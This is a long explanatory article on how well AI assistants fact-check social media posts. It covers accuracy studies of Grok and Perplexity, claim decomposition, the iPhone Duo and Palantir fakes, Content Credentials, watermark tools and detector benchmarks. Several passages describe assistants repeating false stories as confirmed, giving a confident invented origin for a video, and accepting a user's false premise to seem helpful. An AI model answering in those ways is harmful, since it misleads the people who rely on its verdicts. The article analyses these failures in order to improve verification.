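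The accuracy result changed more. In the February version, the researchers compared the assistants' ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another significantly more often, 64.0% of the time. The September version used 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers. Grok-3, a 2025 model, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. For Grok, the gap between the two rates fell from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4.

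Professional fact-checkers agreed with each other at a rate close to 57.9%, so that figure should not be read as an error rate of 42%. Their low agreement suggests that many of these posts have no obvious single rating, as one would expect of posts that mix true and false claims. Grok and Perplexity also disagreed with each other often. When both rated a post, they gave the same rating 52.6% of the time, opposite ratings (true and false) 13.6% of the time, and less sharply different ratings the rest of the time.

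These answers influence what people believe. Renault and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans. Seeing an AI fact-check made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. This is a better result than in the earlier experiment with ChatGPT 3.5. Democrats and Republicans responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

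*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025, in which about 77% of users had called on Grok only once. It found that Grok's replies rarely reached many people beyond the person asking. An error therefore matters mainly to that person, unless others spread it, as happened with screenshots of chatbot answers about the McConnell photo.

None of the models named in these tests came out after September 2026, so the tests cannot show whether current assistants make fewer of these errors.

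### Why the errors happen

The best-supported explanation is that assistants often answer before good evidence exists, or without finding it. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested how much the available evidence matters. They asked AI models to assign PolitiFact's ratings to more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already checked. The 15 models were:

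- from OpenAI, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, a search-enabled version of each, o1 and o3-mini
- from Google, four Gemini 2.0 models
- from Meta, three sizes of Llama 3.2
- from DeepSeek, V3 and R1

The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 1 using macro F1, which gives all six ratings equal weight. For each rating, it combines how often a model was right when it used that rating with how many of the claims deserving it the model found. Standard models working from memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3, and models built to reason step by step scored just 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but the Gemini models did worse with search and almost never cited a web page.

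DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models summaries of the PolitiFact articles most similar to each claim. Scores rose by an average of 233%, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. They conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by their ability to reason about it.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the article about the exact claim being tested was among the top six results 98% of the time, so much of the task was picking the right article and repeating its rating. The experiment shows that a matching fact-check is extremely useful to an assistant, but it provides less evidence about how assistants handle a new post that nobody has checked. The researchers did not test breaking news, and they gave the models all the claims as text.

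Full Fact's trial suggests the same, because several models corrected their answers and cited Full Fact's articles once these were online. The trial had no comparison group, so other news coverage or ordinary variation between answers could explain some of the changes. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reports that Grok also gave inaccurate and conflicting answers as events unfolded during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran.

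When good reporting is scarce, false reports can take its place. During the same war, a story spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. Six days after it first appeared, NewsGuard asked eleven chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. Perplexity's account on X also confirmed the story, citing "multiple credible reports". An assistant that counts reports without tracing their original source can mistake repetition of one claim for independent confirmation. Readers often have no way to notice this mistake, since only 30.4% of the Grok answers in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link.

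A fact-check may also exist but be unavailable to an assistant. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked the programs that AI companies use to read websites, and another 22.6% did not know whether they did. Organisations may have other good reasons to block these programs, but blocking can leave an assistant with only the posts and articles that repeat the false claim.

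A second likely cause is that assistants treat true context as proof that the picture is real. An assistant asked about the shoe post might search for Aldermoor and Pellin, find plenty of coverage of their partnership, and report that the post is confirmed. That coverage would support only one of the four component claims. The errors about the Ryanair window, the ambulances and Artemis II fit this explanation, and the same mistake seems to have led to a wrong rejection in the McConnell answer.

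This cause is inferred, however, because Full Fact's published examples do not show what each model searched for or whether it opened the image. The models also accepted fakes with no obvious event behind them, such as an AI-generated video of a woman in a niqab being told to leave a Tesco supermarket, so they may just be poor at recognising synthetic media. A researcher could test the two explanations by showing assistants similar fakes, half attached to real events and half to invented ones, and comparing how often they accept each kind.

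One of ChatGPT's errors suggests that a model can give a detailed answer without having matched the picture to anything. When asked about a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station, ChatGPT named an Israeli news outlet, a date in October 2024 and a street in Tel Aviv. A reader would reasonably assume that it had found the original footage.

A leading question may also mislead an assistant. If a user asks why Pellin put a watch in a shoe, an assistant trying to be helpful may accept the false premise and explain the design. For fake posts, this too is an inference. It cannot explain most of the errors in Full Fact's trial, where the questions were neutral. Researchers could measure the effect by asking assistants about the same fake posts in both neutral and leading terms.

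## Splitting a post into claims that can be checked separately

When an assistant lists a post's claims separately, it has to say which claim each piece of evidence supports. That makes it harder to mistake coverage of the Aldermoor and Pellin partnership for proof that the shoe is real. Researchers who build automated fact-checking systems call separating claims this way "claim decomposition". They have mostly applied it to written political statements, so a post with a picture needs a few extra steps.

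### The procedure

1. List what the text states and what it takes for granted. "The Aldermoor Pellin One, in shops Friday" states a sale date and takes for granted that there is a shoe to sell.
2. Put what the image purports to show into a sentence. Separate the object from its condition and setting, since someone may have altered only one of these.
3. Note who supposedly made or said the thing, and who posted it. The credit line on the shoe photo names Pellin's press office, but the account that posted it may have no connection with Pellin.
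4. Note the date of the post and the dates of the events it describes. An impossible date can settle a claim before anyone examines the picture.
5. Write down what the reader is meant to conclude. It helps to imagine someone passing the post on to a friend in one sentence, such as "They've teamed up to make a watch shoe."
6. Rewrite each claim so that someone who has never seen the post could check it. "In shops Friday" becomes "Shops will begin selling a running shoe named the Aldermoor Pellin One on Friday 14 August."
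7. Mark which claims depend on others, and in what way.
8. Identify the claim the user cares about.

*FACT5* (Chowdhury, Fang and Muresan, 2025) describes a system that prompts an AI model to produce claims that each contain one idea and need no outside context. The model splits and rewrites in a single step because earlier research had found that this worked best. But rewriting a claim can easily add meaning that the original didn't have. If a post says that someone has been "using" a phone, the claim to check is that they used it, not that they bought it.

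Claims can depend on each other in two ways. One claim may presuppose another. The claim that the shoe goes on sale on Friday presupposes that the shoe exists, so if there is no shoe, that claim is false too. A post may also offer one claim as evidence for another, as this one offers the photo as evidence that the shoe exists. If the photo is fake, the claim that the shoe exists loses that support but could still be true, so an assistant should not reject it just because the photo is fake.

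Users often don't say which claim matters to them. "Is this real?" may be about the photo, the product or the story behind both. Someone about to order the shoe needs to know whether it exists, while an Aldermoor shareholder may care only about the partnership. If the conversation doesn't show which claim matters, the assistant can first check the picture, since that is usually what the question literally refers to, and then the conclusion people are likely to draw from it.

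### The iPhone Duo post

On 9 September 2026, Apple announced its first folding phone, the iPhone Duo (Apple, 2026). The next day an X user posted a picture of one with a badly damaged fold and wrote, "Been using the iPhone Duo for 3 months". When the fact-checking site Lead Stories examined the post on 11 September, a reverse image search found versions of the picture from the time of the announcement with no visible damage, and two online detectors classified the viral version as AI-made.

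The fact-check's headline calls the picture "AI-generated", but the earlier versions suggest that someone used AI only to add damage to an existing picture of the phone. If so, the phone is real and the damage is invented.

Lead Stories also describes the phone as released in September, but Apple only announced it that month. Apple set pre-orders for 16 October and the first sales for 23 October, and Pandey confirmed in *iPhone Duo goes on sale with a $1,999 price* (2026) that sales began that day. The post appeared six weeks before any customer could have had the phone. The dates don't rule out an Apple tester with a prototype, but nothing in the post suggests one. Lead Stories' mistake doesn't change the verdict, since three months' ownership is impossible on either date, but an assistant that copied it would add a false detail to its correction.

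| Claim, written to stand alone | Where it comes from | What it depends on | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple has a folding phone named the iPhone Duo | The text takes it for granted | Nothing else in the post | True |
| The poster had used an iPhone Duo for three months by 10 September 2026 | Text | The phone existing | False for any customer, since sales began on 23 October |
| The phone in the picture is an iPhone Duo | Text and image | The phone existing | Probably true, since earlier versions date from the announcement |
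| The phone in the picture had a damaged fold | Image | The picture being unaltered | False, since the earlier versions show no such damage |
| Three months of folding caused the damage | Text and image together | Both the use and the damage being real | False, because it presupposes use and damage that did not happen |
| The iPhone Duo's fold wears badly in ordinary use | Implied | Only the phone existing, though the post offers the damage as evidence | Unknown on 10 September |

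### Why the fold remains a separate question

The picture was the post's only evidence that the fold wears badly. Showing that the picture is fake removes that evidence, but doesn't show that the fold wears well.

Suppose a buyer thought, before seeing the post, that the fold had a 30% chance of wearing badly, and the picture raised this to 60%. Learning that the picture is fake should take her back to about 30%, not to zero. The fake gives her no reason to go lower, because on 10 September no customer could have photographed a worn fold, however badly the phone was going to wear. In some other cases a fabrication does count slightly against the conclusion, because a person with real evidence has less reason to invent any.

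Genuine evidence came in October, when Siddiqui (2026) described two automated tests in *Durability tests reveal how the iPhone Duo handles thousands of continuous folds*. The YouTuber Tim Pan had a phone folded 10,500 times, and the journalist Joanna Stern had one folded more than 32,000 times. The hinge stayed sturdy and smooth in both tests, but the crease in the inner screen became easier to see and feel. For someone who opens the phone a hundred times a day, 10,500 folds is about three and a half months' use, although a machine doesn't reproduce the effects of pockets, dust or drops.

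Some customers then complained of cracks and pixelated displays after only days of use, according to *Apple to replace iPhone Duos with damaged screens* (Jain, 2026). *Apple finally breaks its silence on iPhone Duo's cracked screens* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that on 26 October Apple acknowledged that inner screens had cracked near the hinge on what it described as a small number of phones, and told affected owners to contact its support service for a replacement.

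The cause is still unclear. *After day-one screen failures, the iPhone Duo is facing more durability questions* (Sharma, 2026) describes two independent investigations. The YouTube channel JerryRigEverything bent a phone until permanent green lines crossed the inner screen and it stopped responding. The repair company iFixit compared owners' reports with a 3D model of the hinge and found that the failures seemed to cluster near its central support. iFixit suggested that a support bar might sometimes fail to drop far enough and so put stress on the screen, but had not confirmed this. By 1 December Apple appeared to be favouring screen repairs over replacement phones (Corbett, 2026, *Apple May Have Quietly Changed The iPhone Duo's Repair Policy*), but that is a claim about how Apple treats owners and not evidence of how common the fault is.

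The implied claim also needs splitting. Machine tests support the claim that the crease deepens with repeated folding. Apple accepts that some screens crack early. Nobody yet knows whether the fold deteriorates over months of normal use, and no ordinary customer will have owned the phone for three months until late January 2027.

If an assistant had told a buyer in September that the fold was fine because the picture was fake, it would have reassured her without evidence. Citing the cracked screens today as proof that the picture was genuine would be just as wrong. The phones that failed in October were not the one in the picture, and sudden cracking is a different fault from gradual wear.

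### An invented advertisement and an invented product

On 7 November 2026 an X account named @PalantirLetter posted a picture of the actresses Margaret Qualley and Madelyn Cline with the singer Sabrina Carpenter. The picture carried the branding of Palantir, which sells AI-powered data analysis tools, and the caption presented the women as appearing "for Palantir". Lead Stories traced the photo to the set of Carpenter's "House Tour" music video. Cline had posted it on Instagram on 12 June without the branding.

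This post makes one true claim, that the three women posed together, and two false ones, that the photo comes from a Palantir advertisement and that the branding was part of the scene. It also implies that the women endorse the company. Finding the original photo settles the claims about the picture but not the endorsement, since a person can endorse a company without appearing in an advertisement. Lead Stories searched two news services for reports of a Palantir advertisement with the three women and found none from established outlets. A campaign with three celebrities would probably have made news, so the lack of reports is reasonable evidence that no advertisement exists, but weaker evidence about the women's private opinions of Palantir.

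Who posted the picture also matters. The account's profile describes its posts as satire and says that nobody featured endorses Palantir, so the poster probably wasn't seriously claiming an endorsement. But a person who receives a screenshot won't see the profile. The assistant should therefore record separately that the advertisement is not real and that the account presents itself as satirical.

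The shoe post combines a real business relationship with an invented photo, the reverse of the Palantir post, so its claims depend on each other differently. The partnership claim doesn't depend on the shoe or the photo. The sale date is false if there is no shoe. The credit line needs its own check, because a company can release a picture of a product it never intends to sell. A statement from Pellin that it did not release the photo would disprove the credit line, but the shoe could still exist, since photos of real products sometimes leak.

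A correction may also lead a reader to conclude that Aldermoor and Pellin will not make a product together. The post never makes that claim, and it doesn't follow from the photo being fake. Their partnership is some reason to expect that they will.

### True statements that leave something out

A post can mislead even if every claim in it is true. Suppose someone writes, "The iPhone Duo's hinge was still smooth after 32,000 folds." Stern's test supports this, but the writer has left out the deeper crease and the cracked screens, so most readers would conclude that the phone is durable.

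*The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) presents TRACER, a system for detecting such omissions, and PolitiFact-Hidden, a dataset for training and testing it. The dataset has 14,994 political claims from PolitiFact, with evidence taken from the fact-checking articles. Each claim is labelled with the evidence it presents, the evidence it leaves out, and the conclusion it suggests. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini produced most of these labels, and people checked samples of them. On 50 samples of the evidence labels, the model and the human checkers agreed 88% of the time.

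Tang and colleagues treat a half-truth as an accurate statement that omits something important. They count PolitiFact's "Mostly True" and "Half True" claims as half-truths and group "Mostly False" claims with the false ones. The dataset therefore tests whether omissions can be detected, and it provides little evidence about posts that contain a fabricated part.

TRACER reviews the verdict of an existing fact-checking system. Applied to the hinge post, it would work roughly like this:

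1. It sorts the evidence into what the claim presents and what it leaves out. The smooth hinge is in the claim. The deeper crease and the cracked screens are not, and neither is another fact from Siddiqui's article, that the phone has no internal earpiece.
2. It writes out the implied conclusion, here "The iPhone Duo is durable."
3. It lists what else would have to be true for that conclusion to hold, such as "The screen lasts as well as the hinge."
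4. It asks whether the conclusion would become less likely if each of these assumptions were false. A phone whose screen fails is not durable, so this assumption matters.
5. It looks among the omitted facts for any that support or contradict the assumptions that matter. The crease and the cracks qualify, but the earpiece has nothing to do with durability.
6. It reconsiders the verdict. If it has found no important omission, the original verdict stands. Otherwise it can change "True" to "Half-True" or "False".

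TRACER's main result is a higher F1 score on half-true claims. F1 is the measure DeVerna and colleagues used, calculated here for a single label on a scale from 0 to 100. TRACER raised the score of HiSS, an existing system that splits claims into parts, from 44.4 to 60.5, which is the source of the "up to 16 points" in the paper's abstract. When Tang and colleagues added TRACER to an AI model that simply reasoned step by step, the score rose from 52.8 to 60.2. The two systems finished almost level, so the larger gain partly reflects HiSS's lower starting score.

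Overall accuracy improved less, from 78.3% to 81.9% for HiSS. Of the 2,000 test claims, 1,501 were false, so a system that answered "False" every time would have scored 75%.

Tang and colleagues also added TRACER's parts to HiSS one at a time. Writing out the implied conclusion and looking for omitted facts that bear on it raised the half-true score from 44.4 to 50.9. Listing the assumptions raised it to 61.2, but the system then called too many other claims half-true, and its average F1 across all three labels fell from 64.7 to 61.7. Checking which assumptions mattered raised the average to 65.7 and lowered the half-true score by less than a point. Every short statement omits something, so an assistant that looks only for missing facts will find fault with almost anything. It also has to check whether the missing fact would change the conclusion.

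The test was easier than the task an assistant faces with a new post. PolitiFact's reporters had already found the relevant omitted facts and included them in their articles, and the researchers removed only the paragraphs explaining the verdict. An assistant has to work out what might be missing and then search for it. TRACER is also based on the assumption that a post invites one clear conclusion, but some posts invite several or no clear one.

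### How well splitting works in automated systems

The more favourable evidence comes from Chowdhury and colleagues, who tested their system on 150 statements that fact-checkers had rated between January 2024 and January 2025. They used two small AI models, Mistral 7B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The system splits a statement into claims and writes questions and search queries for each one. It then searches the web, answers the questions, rates each claim, and rates the whole statement on a five-point scale from false to true.

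The researchers measured error by squaring the difference between the system's rating and the fact-checkers' rating, so a miss by two points counts four times as much as a miss by one. On the first attempt, the average error fell from 3.7 to 1.6 for Mistral and from 2.3 to 1.3 for Gemini, compared with giving each model only the statement. The larger reduction for Mistral given in the abstract, 71.9%, comes from the best of three attempts, which the researchers chose by comparing each one with the correct rating. Someone asking an assistant about a post couldn't choose an attempt this way because they wouldn't have the correct rating.

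The experiment also can't show how much of the improvement came from splitting, because the models that saw only the statement could not search the web. DeVerna and colleagues' work on PolitiFact claims suggests that finding the right information could account for much of the difference. The averages leave out statements that a model called unverifiable. Mistral rated 135 statements on its first attempt with the full system and only 72 without it, so the two averages cover different sets of statements. A fairer test would give both versions the same search results and have only one split the statements into claims.

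Tang and colleagues' results are less encouraging. HiSS, which splits a claim and checks each part, found only 37.9% of the half-true claims in their test. A model that reasoned step by step without this splitting found 63.8%, although it was wrong somewhat more often when it labeled a claim half-true. This comparison isn't clean either, because HiSS ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other method on the newer GPT-4o mini. Two other systems that break the work into smaller questions or tasks found 54.4% and 6.9%, so the results depend heavily on how a system does the splitting.

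A simple explanation for HiSS's low figure is that a system that checks only the parts of a claim has no basis for rating it half-true when every part is true. With TRACER added, HiSS found 66.8%. This supports splitting a post only if the list of claims includes the implied conclusion as well as the stated claims. All the models in these two papers date from 2024 or earlier, so current assistants may split claims more reliably or need less help to notice an omission.

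### Where splitting goes wrong

A claim can change meaning when a checker takes it out of the post. "The phone in the picture is an iPhone Duo" is probably true, but on its own it sounds like confirmation that the picture is genuine. "Three celebrities appear in a Palantir advertisement" leaves out that a satire account made the claim. It helps to keep the original post beside the list of claims and to reread the whole post once each claim has a verdict. The last step in Chowdhury and colleagues' system uses the original statement and the relationships between its claims, as well as their separate ratings.

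Splitting can also make a misleading post look mostly true. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) measures the percentage of a text's small factual claims that reliable sources support. By a similar measure, the iPhone Duo post would score 33%, because two of the six claims in the table are true or probably true. Adding "Apple makes phones", "the iPhone Duo folds", "the iPhone Duo has a screen inside" and "X users post pictures of phones" would raise the score to six out of ten, or 60%, without making the post any more honest. An assistant should leave out claims that nobody doubts and that don't affect the conclusion, and it shouldn't turn the rest into a percentage.

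The more claims an assistant has to judge, the more likely it is to get one wrong. If it judges each claim correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all six claims in the table right only 53% of the time. Real mistakes are often connected, which can be worse. An assistant that wrongly believed the phone had gone on sale in June could accept the three months' use, then find the damage plausible and call the picture genuine. Chowdhury and colleagues warn of the same problem in their system, where a badly split claim leads to the wrong question and then to the wrong search results. It makes sense to start with the claims that many others depend on.

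When an assistant splits a post into claims, the connection between them is the easiest thing to miss. In Chowdhury and colleagues' test, Gemini's most common mistake was rating half-true statements as mostly true, which it did 14 times. The researchers suggest that it gave credit for the parts it could verify and missed faulty reasoning between those parts and the conclusion. The evidence for this is thin. They used another AI model to look for faulty reasoning in the statements, and the two most common kinds, oversimplified causes and hasty generalisations, accounted for three cases each.

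One real claim in Tang and colleagues' test was "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher." Bills did rise while Barack Obama was president, and HiSS rated the claim true. TRACER inferred that the claim implicitly blamed his policies, found that electricity prices had risen faster under George W. Bush, and changed the rating to half-true. The Bush figures are irrelevant to whether bills rose under Obama, so a checker would look for them only after listing "Obama's economic policies caused the rise" as a separate claim. Similarly, the list for the shoe post should include "Aldermoor and Pellin formed their partnership to sell this shoe", because proving that the partnership exists doesn't establish its purpose.

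## Checking the image and the facts beneath it

Assistants need to check the image and the facts beneath it separately, because a verdict on one doesn't settle the other. For the image, it makes sense to start with the method that can answer the most questions.

### Finding the original

A reverse image search uses a picture as the query instead of words. The search engine converts the picture into a numerical description and looks for web pages with similar pictures. One good match can reveal who took a photo, when and where, and what someone has changed since.

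On 17 September 2026, an X user posted two faces side by side, supposedly Melania Trump and Caitlyn Jenner, to argue that they look alike. Lead Stories searched for each half with Google Lens, Google's reverse image search tool. The first search on the Melania Trump half did not find the original, but some results showed more of Donald Trump's face next to hers, and these led to a Reuters photo of the couple at Washington National Cathedral on 21 January 2025. Lead Stories then compared the two versions in Photoshop and found that someone had cropped the photo, blurred it slightly and strengthened its colours, but had not significantly changed her features.

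The search on the Jenner half found only social media posts, with no original in a news publication or photo archive, which was suspicious but not conclusive. An invisible watermark proved that someone had made the picture with OpenAI's tools.

Calling the whole post fake would wrongly reject a real Reuters photo of Melania Trump. But if an assistant said only that her photo is real, it would seem to support the comparison. The post is not evidence that the two women look alike, because only one of the faces is genuine.

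A failed search is weak evidence because a picture may be new, private or missing from the search engine's index. No earlier copies of the McConnell photo turned up in July, as one would expect of a photo taken that day. The Melania Trump search also shows why an assistant should search more than once, using the whole picture, each part of it, and any wider version it finds. The earliest copy it finds may still not be the first one.

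### Signed records

Some image files include a record of where the picture came from and how it was made. These records are called Content Credentials, and an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), maintains the standard for them. Cameras, editing programs and image generators that support the standard add the record to the file with a cryptographic signature, which lets other software check who issued the record and whether anyone has changed the file since.

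An intact record can show both where an image came from and how it was edited. Beebom Gadgets (2026) describes a Google demonstration in which Gemini read from such a record that a Pixel phone had taken a photo and that someone had later edited it with generative AI. Neither "real" nor "AI-generated" would describe that picture properly.

Content Credentials record a file's history, not whether its caption is true. Google tells Google Photos users that the credentials do not show whether a photo is real or fake. An old photo of a Pellin shoe could have a perfect record and still appear in a post that calls the shoe new.

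A broken provenance record doesn't prove forgery. According to Google Cloud, any change made with a tool that doesn't support the standard causes the check to fail, so a newspaper's picture editor using older software could break a record innocently. OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance* advises against treating an invalid record as reliable evidence of origin.

Most pictures on social media have no record of their origin. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which researchers uploaded files with standard signals of AI origin. The platforms labelled only 61% of them and commonly removed the signals. A missing record or AI label is therefore very weak evidence about the origin of a picture saved from X.

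### Watermarks and the tools that read them

SynthID is a watermarking system developed by Google DeepMind. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), it hides an invisible signal in the picture that a matching detector can recover. Because the signal is part of the picture, it often survives changes that would remove a signed record, but it carries less information than the record does.

Public tools for identifying AI-generated content read different marks. Google announced on 7 October that it was launching its SynthID Detector as a standalone service (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The detector reads marks from several companies (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). The Gemini app reads only Google's SynthID marks (Google, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*). OpenAI's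 public verification page currently checks only for signals from OpenAI's own tools. EBU Spotlight (2026), a fact-checking service of the European Broadcasting Union, describes similar tools from Meta and from TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

| Tool | Signals it reads | Files | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Google's SynthID marks, and Content Credentials from supported products | Images, video, audio | Signed-in users, about ten image checks a day |
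| OpenAI's verification page | OpenAI's SynthID marks and Content Credentials | Images, audio, PDFs | Public web page |
| SynthID Detector | SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow | Images, video, audio | Google, Apple or OpenAI account |
| Meta's scanner | Meta's own watermark, Content Seal | Images, video, audio | Public web page |
| TikTok's detector | Watermarks and Content Credentials from ByteDance's tools | Images, video | Public preview |

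The result can depend on the tool. Gemini's SynthID check could not have recognised the OpenAI watermark in the Jenner picture, so a negative result would not have been evidence that the picture was real.

A detected watermark is strong evidence that an AI tool made or edited at least part of a picture. OpenAI warns that detecting one does not confirm that the picture is accurate, unedited or in the right context, or show who made it or why.

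A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Google's help page says that a SynthID watermark can become undetectable after many alterations and that small edits may not carry one. The page therefore overstates the case when it says that if Gemini finds no watermark, Google's AI did not create or edit the picture. OpenAI's guidance more accurately treats "not detected" as an absence of evidence, since the picture may be older than the watermarks, come from an unsupported product or have lost its signals when it was shared.

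OpenAI recommends checking the original file where possible. Google asks users to crop screenshots tightly and not to upload collages, so a checker should submit the two halves of the Trump and Jenner picture separately.

An assistant should say what its verdict is based on. Kohli and Richardson (2025) explained in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that Gemini combines a watermark check with its own reasoning. "This looks AI-generated" could therefore mean that Gemini found a watermark or only that the picture seemed odd. An assistant that can't check for watermarks shouldn't imply that it did.

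### What a watermark says about the scene

People use AI to retouch real photos as well as to invent scenes, and the amount of AI in a picture is a poor guide to how misleading it is. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes two cases that show this. In one, someone used AI to sharpen low-resolution footage, which added details of a face and clothing that the recording never captured. The footage was real, but the sharpened face is no evidence of who the person was. In the other, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photo of a shopfront and submitted the result as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. The claim was false even though almost everything in the photo was genuine.

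After finding a watermark, an assistant still has to work out what the AI changed and whether the change affects the claim. Google's SynthID Detector can highlight the parts of a file most likely to carry the mark, which helps with composites and partial edits. If a reverse image search can find the original picture, comparing the two is better.

An AI watermark on the shoe picture would not rule out Pellin as its source. Yu and colleagues include an advertising campaign that the fashion company Mango openly made with generative AI, and Pellin could do the same for a shoe it really sells.

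Readers can easily miss this distinction. LeeYouk cites a study in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in false claims, as intended, but also made people more sceptical of true claims illustrated with those images. The labels also made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with pictures made by people. An assistant that reports only "this image is AI-generated" could cause the same unwarranted doubt and unwarranted trust.

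### Trained detectors

Some detectors don't need a watermark. Developers train them on large collections of genuine and AI-made pictures to pick up statistical differences between the two. Google sells a detector of this kind to businesses, and InfoQ (2026) reports that it looks for pixel-level flaws, patterns of visual noise and unusual frequencies. Such a detector can work on pictures from many companies' generators, but its result is a guess based on how closely a picture resembles its training examples.

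Yu and colleagues tested how well this works on pictures that had circulated online. They collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Human reviewers included an AI image only if there was evidence about that particular picture, such as a creator's admission or a published investigation. They tested 24 systems: ten dedicated visual detectors, six multimodal language models specialised in forensics, and eight general-purpose models.

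At least 18 of the 24 systems judged 222 of the AI images (37%) to be real. The dedicated detectors had a mean balanced accuracy of 58.0%, where random guessing scores 50%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of AI images a system catches and the share of genuine photographs it accepts. One detector that the researchers trained themselves averaged 95.0% on eight earlier test collections but only 60.6% on this one. A high advertised score may therefore be a poor guide to how well a detector works on pictures from real posts.

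Small edits were especially hard to detect. The collection includes 20 pairs, each with an edited picture and its original. In 17 pairs, most systems classified both pictures as real, and no system correctly distinguished the two versions of the shopfront. Twenty pairs is a small sample, but the result makes sense because most of an edited photo is still genuine.

Using a second detector helps less than one might expect. Yu and colleagues paired each dedicated detector with each general-purpose model and flagged a picture if either classified it as fake. Compared with the general-purpose model alone, the typical pair caught 9.4 percentage points more AI images but also wrongly flagged 9.0 points more genuine photographs.

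The test included only fakes that someone had documented, and 131 of the 600 came from Lead Stories. Fakes that nobody has exposed could be harder to detect. The results also don't show how likely a particular picture is to be fake, because that depends on how common fakes are among the pictures people ask about.

### What a general-purpose model can see

The general-purpose models did better than the specialised systems, with a mean balanced accuracy of 73.1% on images cropped to remove any surrounding post.

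| Model | AI images caught | Genuine photos wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.3% | 3.1% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 57.3% | 5.8% | 75.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46.5% | 1.4% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 61.5% | 16.6% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.5% | 12.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 40.5% | 1.7% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.2% | 1.9% | 67.6% |

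For most of these models, "fake" is a much more informative answer than "real". Gemini wrongly flagged only 10 of the 638 genuine photographs but accepted 240 of the 600 AI images as real. GPT-5.6-sol wrongly flagged about as few genuine photographs but accepted 357 of the AI images.

The models had to judge from the image alone, with extended reasoning switched off or set low, so an assistant that can search and reason for longer may do better. But some models' training data may have included these fakes or the fact-checks about them, which would make their scores higher than they would be on new pictures.

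Part of the general-purpose models' advantage comes from knowledge of the world. Shown a fabricated picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, Kimi noted that the real sign had survived the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025 and also pointed out irregular letters and flames. GPT accepted the picture because the light and terrain looked right. This knowledge is less useful for recent events and could cause errors. A model trained before Apple announced the iPhone Duo might call a genuine photo of one fake because its training data didn't include the phone.

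An assistant should look at the whole post when judging an image, but send only the picture to a dedicated detector. For 126 of the AI images, the researchers had both the original post and a version cropped to the picture. GPT caught 61.9% of these fakes when given the full post and 34.1% from the picture alone. Captions and visible AI labels had provided useful clues. The dedicated detectors did slightly better with the cropped picture.

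Even the best models still have difficulty with images of real events. The collection has 24 pairs, each with a fabricated image and a genuine photograph of the same event. No system classified both images correctly in more than 12 pairs.

### Why matching the caption is not enough

A picture can fit its caption well without supporting all of it. Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested this in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* with CLIP, a widely used model. CLIP converts pictures and text into lists of numbers and scores how closely they match. The researchers took a correct short description of a photo, added one plausible but false detail, and compared the two scores. For a photo of a dog with no skateboard, "a dog on a skateboard" should score lower than "a dog".

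On the main set of 509 comparisons, CLIP scored the correct short description above the one with a false detail only 34.0% of the time, when random choice would give 50%. The figure was only 27.8% when the false detail was a relationship between two things, such as one being on top of the other. Kargi and colleagues think this happens because CLIP was trained to match pictures with whole captions, which did little to teach it to check each part. A version they retrained on the parts of captions reached 76.4%.

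The study did not test chat assistants, which may not judge captions this way, but it is a good reason not to treat a high match score as verification. The caption "A running shoe with a watch face, released by Pellin" might match the picture very well, although no picture of a shoe can show who released it. It is safer to split the caption into separate details and check each one, as with the rest of the post.

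### Confirming a product or partnership

The companies involved are usually the best source on what they have agreed to do. An assistant can check a claimed deal or product in this order:

1. Find each company's own announcement, on its website or a confirmed account. If only one company has announced the deal, the other may see it as a minor arrangement or may not have agreed to it.
2. Note the date of the announcement and look for later updates. A plan from last year may since have changed or been cancelled.
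3. Write down what each company has said it will do, for which products, in which countries and from when.
4. Identify the type of deal. A pilot is a limited trial, a licence gives one company permission to use something the other owns, and an investment buys a share of a business.
5. Look for filings. Companies listed on US stock exchanges generally have to disclose major agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, often within four business days. Small deals may never appear there, so finding nothing doesn't disprove a modest partnership.
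6. For a product, look for a page with a name, a price and a sale date. A trademark or patent application shows interest in an idea but doesn't prove that anyone can buy the product.
7. Compare the result with what the post claims, word for word.

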